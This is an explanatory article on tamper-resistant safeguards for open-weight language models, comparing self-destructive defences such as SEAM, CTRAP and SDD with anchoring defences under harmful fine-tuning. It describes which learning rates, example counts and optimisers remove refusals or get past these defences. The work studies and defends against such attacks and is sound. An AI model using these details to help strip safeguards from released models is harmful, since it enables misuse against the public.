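# Does a tamper-resistant safeguard succeed when the attacked model stops working?

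## Open weights, harmful fine-tuning and what collapse looks like

A tamper-resistant safeguard is a protection that developers train into a language model and that is meant to survive later attempts to remove it. Researchers design these safeguards mainly for open-weight models. Anyone can download and retrain the weights of such a model, which are the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to a prompt. Most proposed safeguards aim to keep the model refusing harmful requests however an attacker retrains it. A few aim to make the retraining ruin the model, so that an attacker who removes the refusals is left with a model that can no longer write a sentence. Researchers disagree about whether a ruined model shows that the safeguard worked.

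### Why safeguards come off, and why the developer cannot put them back

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, a long first stage in which they learn to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers later teach the model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples of polite refusals or rewarding it for answers that people prefer. This leaves the earlier knowledge largely in place, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. More training of the same kind, with compliant answers in place of the refusals, can therefore make that knowledge accessible again.

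A little fine-tuning is often enough to remove a model's safeguards. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) described refusal safeguards that broke down within a handful of updates to the weights, and according to the International AI Safety Report (2025), training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse some protections. Harmless training data can erode refusals too, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may weaken the safeguards by accident. Many people remove them deliberately, and Casper and colleagues put the number of open-weight text models retrained specifically to disable safeguards in the thousands.

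In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it serves from its own computers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing the model, but the copies already on other people's machines would keep working.

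*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, describes open release as one-directional, because a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. The developer also can no longer see who uses the model or for what. A corrected version helps only if users choose to install it, which an attacker will not do, and anyone running the model can switch off filters outside the weights. The largest models need a lot of computing power to run and retrain, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors, but a single attacker who succeeds can pass the altered copy to everyone else.

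Any protection for an open-weight model must already be in the weights on the day of release. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting asymmetry, in which the defender acts once and the attacker controls every later update, including how many there are. Casper and colleagues think that enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard, and that the realistic aim is to make this sufficiently difficult. Tamirisa and colleagues set an upper limit on how difficult it needs to be, since an attacker willing to spend a large fraction of the original pretraining cost could instead train a model with no safeguards.

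### What an attacker does to the weights

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In harmful fine-tuning each example pairs a harmful request with an answer that complies. The training software first computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the example answer a low probability and that falls as the fit improves. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. In its simplest form the update is:

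new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Each such update is called a training step and normally uses a small batch of examples. The length of an attack therefore depends on the number of examples, the batch size and how many times the attacker goes through the data. The default attack in *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) used 1,000 harmful pairs in batches of four, which took 250 steps.

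The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. A rate that is too low barely changes the model in the steps available, while one that is too high makes the updates overshoot and damages abilities unrelated to the examples. This is true of any fine-tuning, harmful or not, and people who train models routinely try several values before choosing one.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources; it freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. For each selected weight matrix, LoRA trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the original. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a LoRA adapter of rank 8 (the width of the thin matrices) trains 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the roughly 16.8 million in the full matrix.

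Harmful fine-tuning is the main form of tampering, but the term is somewhat broader. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for attacking models and comparing the results, uses "tampering" for any modification of a model's weights or of its internal activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer.

### Two numbers for an attacked model

After an attack, researchers usually report a harmfulness score and a capability score.

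To score harmfulness, researchers put a set of harmful requests to the model and have a second model rate the answers. Wang and colleagues use a classifier trained on BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers in 14 categories, and average its ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. Such classifiers are known to tend to base their ratings on affirmative words like "sure", whether or not anything useful comes after. Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o judge the answers as well, and it gave their defended model similarly low marks. Both Hossain and colleagues and Zloczower and colleagues use StrongREJECT, a judge that rates each answer from 0 to 1. To get a high mark, an answer must comply with the request and be specific and convincing.

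The capability score is a model's accuracy on general tests. The most common test is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Wang and colleagues average the MMLU score with scores from three other tests, which cover common misconceptions, completing everyday descriptions, and school science. Most of these questions offer four options, so a model that guesses at random scores around 25%.

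Test accuracy is only an indirect measure of how much a model would help with a harmful project, but it tracks other skills reasonably well. In Hossain and colleagues' experiments, when accuracy on MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU) fell by a tenth or more, results in instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding fell by at least as much in 79 to 89% of cases.

### Collapse

Wang and colleagues built a defence called SEAM, which trains a model before release so that learning to give harmful answers also damages its ordinary skills. They applied it to Meta's chat model Llama-2-7B, attacked the defended model and an undefended copy in the same way, and printed some of the answers.

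Before any attack, the defended and undefended models both refused harmful questions in full, courteous paragraphs. After an attack at a moderate learning rate, the undefended model answered the questions in clear prose, while the defended model still refused as fluently as before. When Wang and colleagues doubled the learning rate, the undefended model again gave coherent harmful answers, but the defended model produced only short words and stray punctuation until the end of the reply, with stretches such as "Answer you can the to a you you you".

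The scores are consistent with the text. The defended model had a capability score of 50.8% before the attack. Over 20 repetitions of the stronger attack it averaged 25.8%, about what guessing would give, while the undefended model stayed at 49.8%. This is collapse, a loss of general ability so severe that the output is incoherent or the test scores are near chance.

The moderate attack also partly damaged the defended model. The model's capability averaged 42.7%, about eight points below the starting value, but it still wrote good English, so someone who read only sample answers would miss the damage.

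The better-known meaning of "model collapse" in machine learning is the gradual degradation of successive generations of models trained on text written by earlier models. That process involves no attacker or safeguard and is unrelated to the collapse discussed here.

A model can lose its abilities under attack even without a self-destructive defence. Hossain and colleagues searched for the training settings that gave the highest harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with no such defence, without regard to any other effect. The highest-scoring settings for full fine-tuning cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. The model lost most of its ability, though 18% is still somewhat above chance because the questions have up to ten options. Studies of collapse therefore need an undefended control, which is the same model without the defence under the same attack. In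 the Llama-2 experiment, the control kept nearly all its abilities, which is good evidence that SEAM caused the collapse at those settings.

### Four outcomes of an attack

Harmfulness and capability can vary separately, so an attack can end in four ways. The figures in the table are from Wang and colleagues' experiments, with harmfulness first and capability second.

| | Capable | Not capable |
|---|---|---|
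| **Not harmful** | Still refusing and capable: defended Llama-2-7B after a weak attack (2.6; 47.9%) | Incoherent: defended Llama-2-7B after a strong attack (0.2; 25.8%) |
| **Harmful** | Harmful and capable: undefended Llama-2-7B after the same strong attack (78.8; 49.8%) | Harmful-sounding but incapable: defended Qwen2.5-3B after a strong attack (52.5; 25.7%) |

The top row shows why readers need a capability score alongside the harmfulness score. The incoherent model has the lower harmfulness score of the two because a string of prepositions contains nothing harmful, so on that score alone it looks like the safest model in the table.

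The Qwen2.5-3B run is odder because the classifier gave its answers a middling harmfulness score even though its test accuracy was no better than guessing. Its answers may have sounded compliant but lacked substance. At the next higher learning rate, its harmfulness score fell to zero while its capability stayed near 25%, which moved it into the incoherent cell.

Some runs do not fit clearly into one cell. Under one attack, a defended Llama-3.1-8B reached a harmfulness score of 12.6 while its capability fell from 55.2% to 35.5%, a large drop that still left it well above chance. How to classify such a run depends on numerical cut-offs, which research groups set differently.

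Researchers generally agree that an attack fully succeeds only if the resulting model is both harmful and capable. Zloczower and colleagues define the attacker's goal as a model that complies with harmful requests and keeps its general ability, so a model whose harmful output is neither fluent nor useful doesn't meet it. Hossain and colleagues likewise count a model as successfully tampered only if it complies more often and largely keeps its capabilities, though they add that this may not be a requirement for every attack. Earlier work did not always set this condition. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues defined the attacker's only aim as lowering the safety score within a reasonable computing budget. They required preserved capability only of the developer's released model, because a developer could otherwise make any model tamper-resistant by overwriting it with noise, leaving a model nobody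 would want.

Defences differ in which cell of the table they try to push the attacker into. Zloczower and colleagues sort fifteen defences by main intended effect. Twelve are anchoring defences, which aim to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour at all, so that the attacker stays in the top left cell. The other three, including SEAM, are self-destructive defences. They accept that harmful training may make progress but try to make it destroy the model's general ability in the process, which puts the attacker somewhere in the right-hand column.

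Supporters of self-destructive defences argue that an attacker left with an unusable model has failed to get what they wanted. Critics answer that a collapsed model shows only that one attempt was badly tuned, and that the attacker still has the original weights and can try again with other settings.

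## How a defence makes later harmful training destroy the model

In a self-destructive defence, the developer chooses the attacker's starting weights so that the changes caused by training on harmful examples also wreck the model's other abilities. No part of the model checks the attacker's training data or triggers a shutdown.

### Task blocking and the first self-destructing models

The name is older than the attempt to make chat models collapse. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, set out a problem they call task blocking. A developer wants to release a model that stays useful for some desired tasks but is so expensive to adapt to a harmful one that an attacker might as well start from scratch. The expense can lie in computing or in data, and Henderson and colleagues studied data. For an attacker with a given number of examples, they measure what the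 released model is worth as:

advantage = best harmful-task score starting from the released model − best harmful-task score starting from random weights

"Best" here means best among all the training procedures the attacker has the resources to try. An ideal self-destructing model gives the attacker an advantage of zero or less. Because the definition lets the attacker retry with another learning rate or a longer run, one failed attack proves very little about whether a model meets it.

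Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) runs one training loop inside another. The inner loop simulates an attacker by taking the current weights, attaching a small output layer for the harmful task and training on harmful examples for a number of steps. The outer loop then changes the starting weights so that the models produced during that attack would have done worse on the harmful task. The same update lowers the loss on the desired task, so that the algorithm does not simply erase the model. MLAC also strengthens the simulated attacker during training by tuning the output layer and the learning rate. On yes-or-no tasks, a model that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, so the algorithm refits the output before scoring it.

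Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on short professional biographies. The desired task was to identify the person's profession, and the harmful task was to identify their gender, which represented a government using people's writing to sort them by identity. They replaced all pronouns with "they" because otherwise even a model with random weights passed 90% accuracy after ten examples. The model was BERT-tiny, which is far smaller than any chat model. Each simulated attacker tried 50 configurations, varying the learning rate, batch size, training length and choice of frozen layers, and had the advantage of choosing the best one using the evaluation data itself.

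The blocked model was almost exactly as useful as random weights for identifying gender, at every dataset size tried, and it could still do the profession task. An older method, which scrubs the unwanted information from the model without simulating fine-tuning, made no visible difference once the attacker had fine-tuned the model. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough for a near-random result, although the real attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps.

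MLAC is an anchoring defence, despite its name. It makes one task hard to teach the model but does not destroy the model, because no part of its objective rewards a loss of profession skill after an attack. Wang and colleagues treat TAR, a method by Tamirisa and colleagues, as MLAC's adaptation to language models. They think this line of work remains vulnerable to strong attacks because its training doesn't tie progress on the harmful task to losses elsewhere.

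### SEAM: setting two gradients against each other

SEAM ties harmful training to worse performance on ordinary tasks. During defence training, Wang and colleagues compute two gradients at the current weights: g_a, the average gradient of the loss on harmful requests with compliant answers, and g_b, the average gradient of the loss on ordinary instructions with ordinary answers. The attacker will move the weights against g_a. If g_b points the opposite way from g_a, this moves the weights along g_b, the direction in which the loss on ordinary tasks rises fastest.

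The cosine of the angle between the two gradients expresses how far they agree. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. SEAM's objective contains this cosine and two other terms:

- coupling loss = cos(g_a, g_b)
- unlearning loss = −(average loss on harmful requests with compliant answers)
- utility loss = average loss on harmful requests with refusals

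Training makes all three as low as it can. A low coupling loss means opposed gradients. A low unlearning loss means that the released model fits harmful answers very badly, so the attacker has further to go. This term could easily run away and damage the whole model, so Wang and colleagues put it through a logarithm and balance it with the utility loss, for which GPT-4o wrote the refusals. It may seem strange to protect general usefulness with refusals instead of ordinary questions and answers, but they report that refusals worked better, because they keep the model's internal handling of harmful prompts stable while the unlearning term pulls at it. The combined objective is:

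total loss = unlearning loss + α × utility loss + β × coupling loss

with α set to 1 and β to 0.01.

Lowering the coupling loss requires second derivatives, which describe how the gradients change as the weights move, because the loss depends on the angle between two gradients. For a model with 7 billion weights, the full table of second derivatives would have about 49 quintillion entries. Wang and colleagues avoid computing it by moving the weights a tiny distance in a chosen direction, computing the gradient again and dividing the change in the gradient by the distance moved. When that distance was much too small or much too large, the estimate was inaccurate, and either the released model got worse or the trap got weaker. Even with this shortcut, the coupling term roughly tripled the training time.

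The defence must not interfere with legitimate fine-tuning, and on the tasks tested it mostly didn't. After ordinary fine-tuning, the defended Llama-2-7B scored 94.4% on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, compared with 94.0% for the undefended model. On arithmetic word problems, the defended model scored 17.3% and the undefended model 18.8%.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the coupling causes the collapse, or whether unlearning alone could have left the model fragile, by removing one loss term at a time and attacking each version at several learning rates. Without the coupling loss, the attacks left general capability largely unaffected. Without the unlearning loss, the model still lost ability under attack, though less than full SEAM. Removing the utility loss left the model's general performance close to guessing, which they attribute to forgetting during the defence training.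 This is good evidence that the coupling term is necessary for the collapse and that unlearning makes it worse.

They also computed gradients on 100 harmful and 100 ordinary batches for one weight matrix in the middle of the network, then plotted a two-dimensional projection of them. The two sets overlap in the undefended model and lie on opposite sides of the plot in the SEAM model. This is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than the ablation because the plot leaves out the direction of greatest variation, along which harmful and ordinary gradients already differ in every model they examined.

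### What one training step does to both losses

A small calculation shows what opposed gradients can and cannot do. Suppose that g_a has length 2, g_b has length 1 and their cosine is −0.5. The attacker takes one plain gradient step at a learning rate of 0.01. To first order, which means treating both losses as straight slopes, the changes are:

harmful loss: −0.01 × (2 × 2) = −0.04

benign loss: −0.01 × (2 × 1 × −0.5) = +0.01

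The attack does one unit of damage to the model for every four units of progress. Lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 makes both changes ten times smaller, so the ratio stays the same. In this simplified picture, ten steps at the lower rate have the same effect as one step at the higher rate, and the attacker gains nothing by going slowly.

A lower learning rate can therefore escape the trap only if the simplified picture is wrong in one of two ways. Real losses curve, and on a sharply curved loss a large step overshoots. Suppose that in a narrow valley, each step at a rate of 0.01 carries the weights across the bottom to a point half as far away on the other side, so they settle within a few steps. At double the rate, each step lands twice as far from the bottom as the last one, and after ten steps the distance has grown about a thousandfold. If the collapse comes from overshooting,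 smaller steps avoid it.

The coupling may also fade. SEAM trains the harmful and benign gradients to oppose each other at the weights it visits, but that opposition may weaken as the attacker's training moves the model away from those weights. An attacker who takes small steps recomputes the gradient often and can change direction as soon as a less damaging one appears, while a large step continues in an outdated direction. Experiments are needed to determine which of these happens in a real model.

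The ratio also explains why SEAM uses unlearning. Each loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right next token (a word or piece of a word). At a ratio of one to four, an attacker who needs to lower the harmful loss by 2 raises the benign loss by 0.5, and the model gives the right token about 1.6 times less probability than before. This is real damage, but not collapse. If unlearning has first raised the harmful loss so that it must fall by 9, the benign loss rises by 2.25 and the probability falls by a factor of about 9.5. These figures assume that the ratio stays constant throughout, which it surely doesn't, but they show why a longer descent damages the model more.

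SEAM's coupling term acts only on the cosine between the harmful-training gradient g_a and the benign gradient g_b, but the damage to the model also depends on the gradients' lengths. For a small gradient step on the harmful loss, the rise in benign loss per unit fall in harmful loss is approximately the negative of the cosine times the length of g_b divided by the length of g_a. Even if the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, this ratio can be close to zero when g_b is much shorter than g_a.

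Plain gradient steps are also a simplification. Wang and colleagues' default attack uses AdamW, a version of the popular Adam method, which divides a running average of each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. Every weight then moves by a roughly similar amount, which can turn a rise in benign loss into a fall. Suppose a model has three weights, where g_a is (3, 1, 1) and g_b is (−1, 1, 1). The cosine is negative, and a plain step with a learning rate of 0.01 raises the benign loss by 0.01. If each weight instead moves by 0.01 against the sign of its entry in g_a, the harmful loss falls by 0.05 and the benign loss also falls, by 0.01, so there is no trap. A negative cosine alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the coupling will survive AdamW's rescaling, although it evidently did in the defended Llama-2, which collapsed under AdamW.

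### CTRAP: choosing where the attack lands

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CTRAP* that unlearning is not enough by itself. They took two copies of Llama-2-7B that other methods had trained to forget harmful knowledge, and trained them on harmful examples. Both resisted at first, but after about 400 steps their loss on harmful examples was as low as an undefended model's. Yi and colleagues attribute this to general adaptability, because a model that can still read, reason and learn from examples will relearn the deleted behaviour. They conclude that harmful training has to destroy the model's general abilities.

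Their design specifies what the ruined model should do, which is to output the word "error" whatever the input. They define:

collapse loss = average of −log(probability of "error") over positions in ordinary dialogue

A model with a low collapse loss is useless. Defence training therefore aims for released weights at which this loss is not low but becomes low after one step of harmful training.

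1. Compute the gradient of the loss on a set of harmful examples.
2. Take a pretend step against it, of size α, to get the weights an attacker would have after one update.
3. Measure the collapse loss at those pretend weights.
4. Adjust the real weights to lower the ordinary safety-training loss plus λ times that collapse loss.

To first order, the collapse loss after the pretend step is about the collapse loss before it, minus α times the dot product of the harmful gradient and the gradient of the collapse loss. Training can lower this by aligning the two gradients, so that learning to comply also means learning to say "error". This is close to SEAM, except that SEAM turns the harmful gradient away from ordinary ability, while CTRAP turns it towards a particular kind of failure. Training can also lower the loss by making the released model say "error" already, and only the safety-training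 loss, which includes helpful answers to ordinary prompts, prevents this. The balance is therefore delicate. Against attacks with 100 harmful examples, the best setting of λ left 2.2% of answers harmful, and a value ten times larger left 12.2%. The size of the pretend step matters about as much, since a step ten times smaller left 12.2% and one ten times larger left 10.5%.

With the preferred settings, the defence worked well on two models and less well on a third. The table shows the share of answers that a moderation model flagged as harmful after fine-tuning on only harmful examples.

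| Model | Harmful examples | Undefended | CTRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 300 | 43.8% | 2.5% |
| Gemma2-9B | 500 | 65.5% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 300 | 21.7% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 500 | 36.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 300 | 36.4% | 2.7% |
| Llama2-7B | 500 | 52.6% | 30.7% |

On Llama2-7B, the defence worked against attacks using up to 300 examples but had largely failed by 500. A defence that damages the model more as harmful training continues should show the opposite pattern, so on this model the attacker seems either to have succeeded before the model collapsed or to have avoided the collapse.

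The evidence that attacked CTRAP models collapsed is weaker than it is for SEAM. In the sample answers, the attacked CTRAP model begins a sentence and then repeats "error" to the end, which clearly shows collapse. But the main results cover only harmfulness scores and accuracy after harmless fine-tuning, where CTRAP came within a point of ordinary safety training on average. They include no test of general ability after a harmful attack. Yi and colleagues do plot the collapse loss during attacks and say that it rises when collapse is triggered. By their own definition it should fall, because a model that always outputs "error" has a collapse loss near zero. The plot is poor evidence either way until this discrepancy is explained.

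Yi and colleagues designed their defence for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, where an attacker can upload training examples but cannot access the weights. Developers apply the method entirely before release, so they can also use it on open-weight models, although attackers are harder to stop there.

### SDD: good answers to the wrong questions

The last of the three designs, *SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), changes only the training data and needs no simulated attack or second derivatives. The researchers took harmful requests from 14 categories and paired each with a well-written answer to an unrelated question. For instance, a request for ways to bully a child online gets a passage about J. K. Rowling. They picked the answers at random from public instruction datasets and used a text-similarity model to replace any that were too close to the request. The developer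 then fine-tunes the model on the resulting set of about 8,000 pairs in the ordinary way.

The released model therefore changes the subject instead of refusing. Chen and colleagues defend this as a relaxed safety goal, which requires only that the model avoid giving harmful answers. They also built a variant that explicitly refuses before going off topic.

Why should this make the model fragile? Chen and colleagues describe harmful fine-tuning as a contest between two answers to the same request, the attacker's harmful answer and the one the model would have given. Training makes the harmful answer more likely to win:

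chance of winning = h / (h + o)

where h and o are the relative strengths of the harmful and the original answer. Raising this fraction pushes o down as well as h up. If the original answers are fluent, informative prose of every kind, then the attacker is training the model away from fluent, informative prose.

The argument doesn't explain why suppressing unrelated answers would damage a model more than suppressing ordinary refusals. Refusals are fluent prose too, and harmful fine-tuning makes them less likely in undefended models, yet those models mostly keep their abilities. Unrelated answers may differ because they are drawn from the whole range of ordinary tasks and share more with the model's general skills, but the formula doesn't show that. Chen and colleagues also give a theorem, for a much simplified model, that harmful fine-tuning lowers general accuracy under some conditions.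 The theorem establishes that such damage is possible, and the experiments have to show whether it happens.

Chen and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-chat with 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples. The SDD model gave no answers with the highest harm rating after any of the attacks, while the undefended model's share was 50%, 80% and 80%. This share leaves out answers with lower harm ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, the SDD model's average rating was between 1.6 and 2.6, while the undefended model's rose above 4.5. Before any attack, the SDD model already averaged 2.1, compared with 1.1 for the undefended model, which refused.

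Harmful fine-tuning also lowered the SDD model's MMLU score from 47.0% to 29.3%, close to guessing. Its score on OpenBookQA, which has four-option science questions, fell from 33.0% to 13.8%, worse than guessing. Both scores rose slightly after harmless fine-tuning, so the damage is specific to the harmful data. But the capability results don't include an undefended model for comparison, so we cannot tell how much of the drop SDD caused.

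### Fifteen defences and four kinds of objective

Zloczower and colleagues count three of their fifteen defences, SEAM, CTRAP and SDD, as self-destructive. They also sort all fifteen by the mathematical form of the training objective and find four templates. In the table, L(θ) is the loss of ordinary safety training at weights θ. This training rewards refusals to harmful requests and good answers to everything else.

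| Template | Objective | Anchoring | Self-destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | largest L(θ + δ) over small disturbances δ, plus a capability term | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote | |
| Information removal | L(θ) − β × harmful loss + α × a penalty on usable structure in the activations | RepNoise, KT-IPA | |
| Look-ahead | L(θ) + λ × a penalty at the weights after a simulated attack | Booster, Antibody, KT-IPA, MLAC, TAR | CTRAP |
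| Coupling | L(θ) + a term tying harmful progress to benign loss | | SEAM, SDD |

KT-IPA appears twice because it combines two templates. AntiDote is a borderline case because Zloczower and colleagues list it under the robust basin but also describe it as a look-ahead method, since it trains against simulated LoRA attacks. LoX has the same aim as the other robust-basin methods but involves no further training. It strengthens the main directions in which safety training has already changed the weights.

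Robust-basin methods train the model to keep refusing despite small changes to its weights or activations. Vaccine, for example, perturbs the activations at every layer. Information-removal methods target the model's knowledge instead. RepNoise, for example, pushes the activations produced by harmful text towards random noise, which leaves later training less information to build on. Both approaches are purely forms of anchoring.

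The same look-ahead equation serves both strategies. Booster and CTRAP each simulate one harmful training step and differ only in what they penalise afterwards. Booster penalises the model if the step lowered the harmful loss, while CTRAP penalises it if the model still works.

A single method can also combine the strategies. SEAM anchors the model by training refusals and raising its loss on harmful data, and it adds a coupling term so that later harmful training destroys the model.

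Some related work is outside the fifteen. Wang and colleagues describe Token Buncher, a 2026 method by Feng and colleagues, as a self-destructive defence against harmful reinforcement learning. In this kind of attack, the attacker rewards the model for harmful answers instead of supplying them. Zloczower and colleagues cite *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, a 2025 workshop paper by Rosati and colleagues, among methods that reshape the loss landscape, but they do not place it under either strategy.

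Zloczower and colleagues' main point is that each template models the attacker in a limited way, as a small disturbance, a short simulated run or a link between gradients at the particular weights the developer trained. Real attacks last longer. CTRAP's training simulates one plain gradient step, while the 500-example attack Yi and colleagues used to test it runs for 1,000 steps.

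## The argument that an unusable model is a defeated attack

Supporters of self-destructive defences count a ruined model as a success for the developer, because the attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable. Collapse removes the capability, so the attack fails even if the model no longer refuses harmful requests.

Let H be the model's harmfulness after an attack and C its capability, and let h and c be the levels that each must exceed for the model to be of use to the attacker. Then:

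attack succeeds: H > h and C > c

attack fails: H ≤ h or C ≤ c

The developer succeeds if an attack either leaves the model's harmfulness low or destroys its capability. A pure anchoring defence must keep harmfulness low under every attack, but a defence that can also collapse the model can let harmfulness rise, as long as the model loses its capability at the same time.

### What the attacker is after

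Critics of these defences accept the first premise, that an attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that current defences do not yet offer durable protection, but they too hold that a defence succeeds if it prevents either harmfulness or capability.

Hossain and colleagues require preserved capability because their search otherwise favoured models that might have been too damaged to help anyone. A high harmfulness score then no longer indicated much danger. They call the requirement a safeguard against overfitting to the safety score.

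Both sides therefore agree about any single ruined model and disagree only about what it proves about the next attempt.

The premise is more secure when the model collapses completely than when it is only partly damaged. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), which proposes conditions that a successful defence should meet, gives phishing as an example of what an attacker may want. Phishing emails need fluent, plausible prose, which a model can still write after forgetting some college chemistry. The same loss could make the model useless to someone who wants help with a long technical project. A model that prints only prepositions and commas is useless for both purposes. Hossain and colleagues' caveat that some attacks may not need preserved capability therefore matters mostly for partly damaged models.

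### Five learning rates on Llama-2

The second premise is that attacks on a defended model end in refusal or collapse. The main evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested SEAM on Llama-2-7B. They ran their default attack (1,000 harmful examples, 250 steps) on the defended model and an undefended copy at five learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest. They repeated each attack with 20 random seeds, which vary the random parts of a run.

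The table gives the averages. Guessing would give a capability score of about 25%. Before the attacks, both models had a harmfulness score of 5.0, and the undefended model had a capability score of 51.6%, compared with 50.8% for the SEAM model.

| Learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: capability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 51.7% | 2.6 | 47.9% |
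| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 50.6% | 3.1 | 42.7% |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 49.7% | 5.5 | 39.3% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 49.8% | 0.2 | 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 50.2% | 0.0 | 26.6% |

The undefended model became harmful at all five rates and never lost more than two points of capability. An attacker would have got much the same result at any of the four higher rates, but nothing comparable from the SEAM model at any of the five. Luck doesn't explain the difference, because the standard deviation of the SEAM model's scores across seeds was at most 1.4 points.

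Wang and colleagues consider a model compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10% and its capability score exceeds 30%. Both thresholds are low, which makes the test demanding for the defender. The harmfulness threshold is only five points above the intact model's score, and a SEAM model with a capability score of 30% would have kept only about a fifth of its original margin over guessing. None of the five attacks produced a model that exceeded both thresholds, and neither did the other attacks in the same group of tests on Llama-2, which varied the number of examples, the optimiser and whether the attacker used LoRA.

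Wang and colleagues conclude that SEAM creates a "no-win situation" for the attacker, because a gentle attack leaves the refusals in place and a forceful one makes the model unusable.

### Refusals at low rates, collapse at high ones

Collapse explains the result in only two of the five rows. At the three lower rates, the SEAM model's capability stays well above 30%, so only its low harmfulness keeps it from counting as compromised. The model still refuses at these rates, and its refusals are in good English at the one rate of the three for which Wang and colleagues print answers. This is the kind of success an anchoring defence is designed to achieve. But the model is also damaged, and at a rate of 0.00008 it has lost almost half of its margin over guessing.

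At the two highest rates, the harmfulness score is again far below 10. These low scores are weak evidence about refusals, because incoherent text scores close to zero whether or not the model would otherwise have complied. Perhaps the model would have kept refusing anyway, in which case the collapse was unnecessary.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues makes that unlikely. They varied β, the weight of the coupling loss, and attacked each version at two learning rates. Cutting β to a tenth of its normal value made almost no difference. When they cut it to a hundredth, the model still refused after the attack at a learning rate of 0.00005, with a harmfulness score of 3.3 and capability of 48.7%. At 0.0001, the same model reached a harmfulness score of 67.5 and kept a capability of 47.3%, which is the result an attacker wants. SEAM's refusals can therefore survive the milder attack with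 very little coupling, but not the stronger one. With β at its normal value, the stronger attack makes the model collapse instead. This is probably the best evidence that the collapse is useful as a defense.

Other defences failed in the same range. Most of those Wang and colleagues compared with SEAM resisted the weakest attack, but from 0.00008 upwards their harmfulness scores rose sharply while their capability barely changed.

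For the combination to work, the collapse must begin before the refusals fail. If the refusals fail at a lower learning rate than the one that collapses the model, every rate in between gives the attacker a model that is both harmful and capable. None of the five rates tested on Llama-2 falls in such a gap, though the SEAM model's harmfulness is highest at 0.00008, the last rate before the collapse. Raising the rate by another quarter reduces its capability from 39.3% to 25.8%, and the experiment has no measurement in between. Such a failure did occur in two of the four other models that Wang and colleagues defended with SEAM, each of which crossed the researchers' threshold for compromise at one of the five rates.

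### Why the collapse has to be selective

So far, nothing in the argument requires the model to survive harmless training. A model that fell apart under any fine-tuning at all would defeat everyone who tried to fine-tune it for harm. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* accepts this. It lists four conditions for a defended model:

- resistance, meaning that harmful training does not push harmfulness past a limit set by the developer;
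- stability, meaning that the released model performs about as well as the original;
- generalisation, meaning that the resistance extends to harmful examples that the developer never saw;
- trainability, meaning that the model can still learn harmless tasks about as well and as quickly as before.

The paper treats trainability as optional, because a model without it would still be protected against harmful fine-tuning.

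Trainability matters because people download open weights partly to adapt them. A hospital may want a model that uses its own terminology, and a researcher may want one that handles a language the developer neglected. If any training triggered the collapse, these users could only use the model as released. A partial collapse could be worse for them, because a company might deploy a damaged but still fluent model without noticing the damage.

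Safety would suffer as well. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* warns of strong social pressure to undo such a defence from people who want to train the model and have no bad intentions. If they developed and shared a way to remove the defence, it would work just as well for an attacker. Users could also switch to another open model without the defence, which would then protect a model that few people use.

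The selectivity should follow from the way SEAM works. The earlier calculation with opposed gradients also runs in reverse. Suppose again that the harmful gradient has length 2, the benign gradient has length 1 and their cosine is −0.5. This time an honest user takes one plain gradient step on ordinary data, at a learning rate of 0.01. To first order, the changes are:

benign loss: −0.01 × (1 × 1) = −0.01

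harmful loss: −0.01 × (2 × 1 × −0.5) = +0.01

Harmless training makes the model better at the ordinary task and slightly worse at producing harmful answers, so in theory it moves the model away from the trap.

Wang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning both versions of Llama-2-7B on four harmless tasks. The figures are scores after fine-tuning.

| Task | Undefended | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| SST2: judging whether film reviews are positive | 94.0% | 94.4% |
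| AGNEWS: sorting news articles by topic | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| GSM8K: arithmetic word problems | 18.8% | 17.3% |
| AlpacaEval: answering open-ended instructions | 40.4% | 43.7% |

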